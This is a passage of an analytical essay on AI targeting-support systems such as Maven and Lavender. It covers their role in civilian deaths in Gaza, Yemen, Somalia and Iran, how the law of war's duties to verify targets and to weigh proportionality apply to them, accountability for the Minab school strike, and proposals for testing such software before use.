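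The increase in deaths per strike could be chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31, and samples that small can easily differ this much without any underlying change. A few very deadly strikes can also dominate an average. The Pentagon accepted that its 2025 attacks on a port and a detention centre in Yemen had killed 80 and 68 civilians respectively, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). Those two attacks account for roughly two-thirds of the known deaths in a campaign of more than 1,000 strikes.

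The rules for US strikes in Somalia had also changed before Maven arrived. The Intercept (2019) reported that nine months earlier, in March 2017, President Trump designated parts of the country "areas of active hostilities", which lifted Obama-era restrictions. Commanders had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Shabibi acknowledges this change and adds that it let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes.

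The timing also suggests that policy drove much of the increase. US Africa Command reported 35 strikes in 2017 and 47 in 2018, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019). Almost all of the 2017 strikes must have come before Maven. Amnesty International said in the same article that strikes had tripled since 2016. If so, there were about 16 in 2016, and the number had more than doubled before the software was in use. Maven therefore cannot have started the rise, though it may have helped to sustain or extend it.

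A fair test would compare strikes that used AI with strikes that did not, under the same rules, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Even in a single case, AI's role is hard to establish. The American military admitted one civilian casualty from a strike in February 2024, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A Central Command official had told Bloomberg that the military was using computer vision to find threats, and Airwars concluded that AI had assisted the strike. The military reportedly says it has no way of knowing whether a particular strike used AI. Its casualty reviews do not examine the targeting technology, so they could not determine whether this one did.

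Shabibi describes one attack in which the software's contribution is clearer. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, a survivor who lost an arm, said that he and the two friends who were killed were farm labourers on their way home. The military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, Maven correctly detected a vehicle but people wrongly decided that it was hostile, a decision they might not have made without the detection.

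### Whether software or policy causes the harm

Experts whom +972 Magazine interviewed about Gaza put most of the responsibility on people. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch said the technology was a problem, but that the army's use of it came down to "human decisions". The technology writer Brian Merchant said the trouble was what AI "lets militaries do", because it gives them a rationale for violence they already intended. The Arab Reform Initiative likewise holds that AI amplified failures that already existed in Gaza.

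The evidence about permitted deaths supports those who blame policy rather than software, since people, not a program, raised the limit from 10 civilians to 20. But policy and software multiply each other's effects. A rule that permits 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant has little effect while an army can name only a few dozen targets, and a list of 37,000 names leads to no deaths if commanders refuse to strike homes. If an army doubles the civilian deaths per strike and triples the number of strikes, total civilian deaths rise sixfold, and there is no single correct way to divide the increase between the two causes.

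This also means better software could reduce harm under stricter rules. David Deptula told Air & Space Forces Magazine that in 2015 it could take over 45 days to get a target in Syria approved, because approval sometimes required complete certainty that no civilian would be hurt. A tool that established this in a day would save time without lowering the standard. If commanders relaxed the standard, they would use the time saved for more strikes.

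### The Pentagon's civilian-protection tools

The Pentagon has started building tools of this kind. Its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence helped develop a "civilian environment layer" for Maven, meant to show commanders more about the people and services around a target. The center also built a prototype assistant on AskSage, an AI platform that the Army uses. In one Army exercise, the assistant reportedly cut the time needed to produce civilian assessments by 97%, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). Shoker and Dorsey describe the same result as a cut in the time needed to validate information about the civilian environment.

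A 97% cut in time shortens a ten-hour assessment to 18 minutes. That could matter a great deal, because staff in a fast campaign may skip an assessment that takes ten hours. A defence official told The Intercept that the Maven tool gave civilians a "better layer of protection", and several Army units have asked for the assistant.

But the percentage measures speed, not whether the assessments were correct, whether anyone checked them against what was on the ground, or whether a commander cancelled or changed an attack because of them. Shoker and Dorsey point out that nobody has independently verified the figure, and results from one exercise may not carry over to a city under bombardment.

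Most of the people who would use and check these assessments have gone. DoD OIG (2026), a report by the Pentagon's inspector general, found that by February 2025 the department had made progress on its plan to reduce civilian harm by hiring dedicated staff and issuing policies. But during 2025 the centre shrank from 40 people to nine, and Central Command's ten-person team has since been cut to one. The Pentagon also abandoned a database for tracking civilian harm, and without such records it cannot find out whether its new tools are saving anyone. In May 2026 Cooper said that the United States had no means of corroborating reports of strikes on hospitals and schools in Iran, and that he knew of one active civilian casualty investigation.

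## What the law of war requires of attackers who use these systems

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains most of the rules on how to conduct an attack. Israel, the United States and Iran are not parties to it, but many of its rules are also customary law, which binds states whichever treaties they have joined. The duty to verify targets is probably one of these customary rules, in wars against armed groups as well as wars between states, according to *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025). A commander has the same duties whether a tip comes from an informant or a program, but a program's probability score helps with some duties more than others.

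### From verification to cancellation

Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. "Feasible" means practicable, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. Wolf reads this to mean that an attacker must make a check if its benefit to civilians outweighs its military drawbacks, such as delay, extra staff or fighters who get away. Few rules of IHL allow this kind of weighing. For example, a state cannot excuse a deliberate attack on civilians by saying that sparing them would have been too great a military disadvantage.

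His first proposed precaution for choosing what the software looks for is to measure how often it wrongly picks out civilians, because the value of further checks depends on that rate. On a list of 1,000 people, a change that halves the errors removes 100 civilians if two in ten of those listed are civilians, but only five if one in a hundred are. In the second case, the military disadvantage of the change may outweigh the benefit. An extremely high error rate that reviewers fail to correct could make the attacks indiscriminate, which IHL forbids outright.

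Lawyers who apply this need to be careful about which error rate they use. Wolf defines his error rate as the share of non-targets whom the software classifies as targets, but his examples use the share of proposed targets who are civilians. Where fighters are rare, the second figure can be much higher than the first.

Human reviewers reduce the danger only to the extent that they catch the software's errors. If an hour-long review of each name caught half of Lavender's reported errors, it would remove about 1,850 names and occupy a hundred officers for nine or ten weeks. It is hard to see why that would be too much time to spend on junior militants whom Israel had not routinely tracked before the war, except where one of them was about to attack.

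A high score does not itself make anyone a lawful target. Wolf distinguishes the facts that make a person targetable, such as carrying munitions for an armed group, from indirect signs that tend to accompany them. Even a uniform is an indirect sign, though usually a very reliable one. Where fighters wear no uniform, software has to combine weaker signs. In Wolf's invented example, someone who shows all ten signs has a 90% chance of being a fighter, and someone who shows nine may have an 80% chance. Requiring all ten signs spares more civilians but misses more fighters, so the commander has to justify how many to require.

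The attacker must also find the right person. A soldier can fire at a man in enemy uniform without knowing his name, but an army that draws up a target list from data must decide first that someone is a fighter, and later that the man in the house is the one on the list. Wolf argues that the duty to verify covers both decisions. If each decision were right 90% of the time, and the errors were independent, only 81% of strikes would be right on both counts.

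Article 50 adds that an attacker must treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but does not define how much doubt is enough. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that the rule applied only to substantial doubt remaining after an assessment of the available information. Reviewers can use a score to find the weakest cases. But a fixed threshold decides the status of everyone above it, and reviewers may never consider a fact about one man, such as his job in the civil defence. Lowering the threshold because targets have run short reverses the presumption of civilian status, since a shortage of targets is not evidence against anyone.

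Article 57 also requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians, and to choose weapons and tactics that avoid or at least minimise harm to them. Meeting this duty depends much more on where and when the army strikes a man than on how likely he is to be a fighter. Wolf observes that attacking listed men at home would seem to maximise the harm to others. Software that can report when a man comes home could presumably also report when he leaves, although a moving target is harder to hit.

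Finally, Articles 51 and 57 contain the rule of proportionality. The attacker must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the expected civilian harm would be excessive, or that the target is not military. Software may estimate how many people are in a building, but it cannot calculate what is "excessive", because the law sets no number. A flat limit of 20 civilian deaths for any junior militant cannot replace a judgement about each attack, since one militant may be firing rockets and another guarding a storeroom.

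### Legal tools, hasty users

In the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024), Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point, finds "nothing inherently unlawful" in using the Israeli systems. An analyst could do the Gospel's work by hand, but more slowly and with a greater risk of missing something. Analysts can apparently see the raw intelligence behind each of its suggestions, a more senior officer evaluates their conclusions, and a separate planning cell decides whether to attack. On this view, 20 seconds spent on Lavender's output is one step among several. Analysts also need much less time to verify a rocket launcher than a suspected fighter who is not fighting at the time.

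Schmitt adds that officers often trust their own instincts over a machine's output, and that this scepticism can also endanger civilians. He says he has no first-hand knowledge of how Israel used the systems, but he finds reports that analysts accepted the output without further assessment "especially troubling".

His main point, that legality depends on how the tools are used, holds whatever happened in Gaza. His optimism about the tools is less well supported. He describes Lavender as a database that does not itself identify anyone as a fighter, which is close to the IDF's account and hard to reconcile with Colonel Yoav's lecture. Later steps can make up for a hasty review only if someone checks again whether the man is a fighter, and a planning cell busy with the choice of bomb and the number of bystanders may assume that he is.

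Bo and Dorsey (2024), in *The ‘Need’ for Speed*, start from the press reports that Schmitt treats with caution. They argue that the speed and scale of target production, combined with the complexity of the data, may make human judgement "impossible or, de facto, meaningless" even where a person formally decides. They quote an Israeli source who told +972 Magazine that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". Constant care is difficult to exercise under that measure. They also argue that action bias, the tendency to act even when doing nothing would be better, makes a long target list likely to lead to more strikes. But they do not call the tools unlawful in themselves, and they acknowledge that very fast decisions are a legal problem with or without AI.

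*The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?* (Dorsey, 2025) extends the argument to proportionality. In 2011 the American military introduced numerical limits on expected civilian deaths, above which a commander had to seek higher approval. The limits were procedural and did not define what was lawful, but Dorsey argues that they still anchor commanders' judgement. A commander with authority to accept 20 deaths may come to see 15 as acceptable and stop looking for ways to reduce the number, although the law requires all feasible precautions first. The Pentagon had dropped the limits from its doctrine by 2018. Dorsey fears that software will revive the habit by supplying more numbers that seem objective. She also worries that commanders will lose the ability to judge for themselves, and cites a medical study in which doctors became worse at detecting cancer after relying on AI.

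The anchoring effect is plausible, but she offers no measurements of commanders' decisions. A numerical limit can also protect civilians. When American commanders set the limit at zero, any strike expected to kill a civilian needed senior approval. The danger comes from setting limits high and from treating any limit as permission.

Schmitt largely agrees with Bo and Dorsey about the law itself. He does not defend officers who approve names without reading them, and Bo and Dorsey's objections would be much weaker if reviewers had time to check the software's proposals. They disagree mainly about what happens in practice. Armies could help settle this by publishing how often reviewers reject proposals and how long reviews take.

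### Whether better technology raises the standard

Schmitt considers it at least arguable that failing to use AI targeting systems would sometimes breach the duty to take precautions. Shoker and Dorsey, who are far more critical of the tools, agree that technology can raise the legal standard by making more precautions feasible. In 2000, a committee advising the prosecutor of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had already written that commanders must direct their forces to use "available technical means to properly identify targets".

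An army that can search the records of two million people for signs of militancy can probably also search for evidence that a listed man is a nurse, or that a barracks has become a school. If it runs only the first search, it will struggle to argue that the second was not feasible. Buying the software does not satisfy the duty to verify targets, however, because an unreliable tool may add errors instead of removing them. A poorer army also does not break the law merely because it lacks the tool.

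A web search, without any AI, could have found the school at Minab, and planners had reportedly chosen the target in advance, so they were not reacting to an enemy about to fire. Human Rights Watch (2026) told the UN Human Rights Council in March that the United States appeared not to have taken all feasible precautions. The United States and Israel chose when to attack, and planners could have left unchecked sites off the first day's list, which weakens any American defence that analysts had too many targets to recheck before the war began. The checks that Central Command later added to Maven do not prove that the same checks were available in February, but they will make this defence harder to use again.

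### Mistakes and responsibility at Minab

An attacker who hits a civilian by mistake has not necessarily broken the law. According to Schmitt, the standard is whether the attacker had reasonable grounds to believe that the target was lawful, so an honest belief is not enough if a reasonable commander with the same information would have doubted it.

Wolf's precautions suggest a test for when relying on software is reasonable, though he offers no single test himself. The army should know the system's error rate under similar conditions, use a threshold it can defend, and give reviewers the time and information to judge whether a proposed target looks right. Knowing that a system is wrong one time in ten does not make every attack based on it unlawful, because human analysts are sometimes wrong too. But an army that knows the error rate and skips a feasible check cannot call the resulting deaths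 honest mistakes.

In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had mistaken it for another building. The committee that reviewed the bombing insisted that attackers identify targets properly, but it advised against prosecuting anyone. It reasoned that the aircrew had attacked the target they were given and that senior leaders had relied on wrong information from another agency. When many people and databases contribute to a mistake, it may be impossible to find any one person guilty.

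Minab looks harder to excuse because, according to CNN's sources, senior officials ignored repeated warnings about outdated intelligence. A person is reckless if they know of a serious risk and go ahead without justification. In an analysis two weeks before its statement to the council, Human Rights Watch (2026) explained that serious violations of the laws of war are war crimes if individuals commit them deliberately or recklessly. It also said nobody had presented evidence of a military objective on the school grounds.

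In September 2026 the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), an article on the anti-war site Antiwar.com, quotes the finding. The mission concluded that American forces had aimed at a school building without verifying it thoroughly enough to learn what it was, a failure it called "beyond mere negligence". It rejected the possibility that missiles meant for the neighbouring base had hit the school by accident. Anzalone writes that the United States "intentionally targeted" a school building, but the mission based its finding on recklessness, not on an intent to kill schoolchildren.

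The mission reached the same conclusion about a strike that killed 22 people at a sports hall in Lamerd, though the United States denies carrying it out. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports that the mission also found that the Iranian government had committed crimes against humanity against its own people.

"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. A prosecutor would have to prove what particular people knew, and the International Criminal Court's statute generally requires intent and knowledge, which is more than recklessness. The mission's reasoning applies whether or not AI proposed the target, because ignoring warnings about a paper list would be just as reckless.

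Where software does contribute, Scharf and Bazzy ask in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes* (2026) whether blame should fall on programmers, procurement officers, operators, battlefield commanders or their superiors. If CNN's sources are right, the evidence at Minab points towards the senior officials who dismissed the warnings. State responsibility is a separate matter. Schmitt notes that a state answers for its armed forces even when they exceed their authority, so the lack of a guilty individual would not clear the United States.

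### Testing before use

Article 36 requires parties to the Protocol to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. A program that proposes targets is not obviously any of these. Bo and Dorsey concede that decision support systems do not "squarely" fit the category. They still recommend legal reviews, because the systems can have effects comparable to those of weapons and because an army could reprogram some of them to work semi-autonomously. The United States is not a party to the Protocol but reviews new weapons anyway. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* reports that the main US directive on autonomy in weapons does not cover software that recommends targets.

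Even if Article 36 does not apply, Article 57 gives an army a reason to test its targeting software, because an army can hardly claim to have done everything feasible to verify its targets if it has never measured how often the software is wrong. Whether Article 36 applies may therefore matter less than it seems. A weapons review still has the advantage of taking place before the first attack, whereas breaches of Article 57 usually come to light after people have died.

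The American military used large language models in Iran, but Shoker and Dorsey argue that current tests of these models fall well short of what the law requires. The companies that develop the models set most of their own safety standards, and the tests that determine whether a model is safe to sell do not cover international law or military decision support. Developers mostly compare models in controlled conditions, which reveals little about how officers will use them under pressure. Legislation such as Illinois's SB315 concentrates on catastrophic risks and has tended to leave out targeting software. Shoker and Dorsey want states to test the model together with its data, its operators, the command structure and the pace of work, and to prove before deployment that the whole system can operate lawfully.

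One simple part of such a test would be to plant known civilians in a target list, have officers review it at the pace of a real campaign, and count how many of the civilians they catch. Testers could then repeat this with a list compiled by human analysts. The comparison matters because, as Wolf says, there is no intrinsic reason why software must make more errors than people, and demanding perfection could preserve a worse method. Independent auditors with security clearance could examine the results, since armies would object that publishing them would help their enemies.

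The Pentagon is moving in the other direction. According to Shoker and Dorsey, Pete Hegseth has described safety and legal practices as "operational risks" and ordered a second "ruthless review" of the uniformed lawyers in the Army, Navy and Air Force. These lawyers advise commanders on whether an attack is lawful, so they would be the natural people to insist on seeing test results.

International talks have concentrated on autonomous weapons. The expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has a mandate for those weapons only, so even a new agreement there would not by itself cover decision-support systems such as Lavender or Maven. In 2024, Bo and Dorsey advised against widening the group's mandate because that might delay its work, and suggested that the UN General Assembly take up decision support instead. The Assembly's resolution 80/58 provides for a broader discussion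 of military AI, but its resolutions on such matters do not bind states.

The US Congress already requires the Pentagon to report annually on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, and the latest report showed that the centre had lost most of its staff. Congress could likewise require the Pentagon to report the error rates of targeting software, in a classified annex if necessary.
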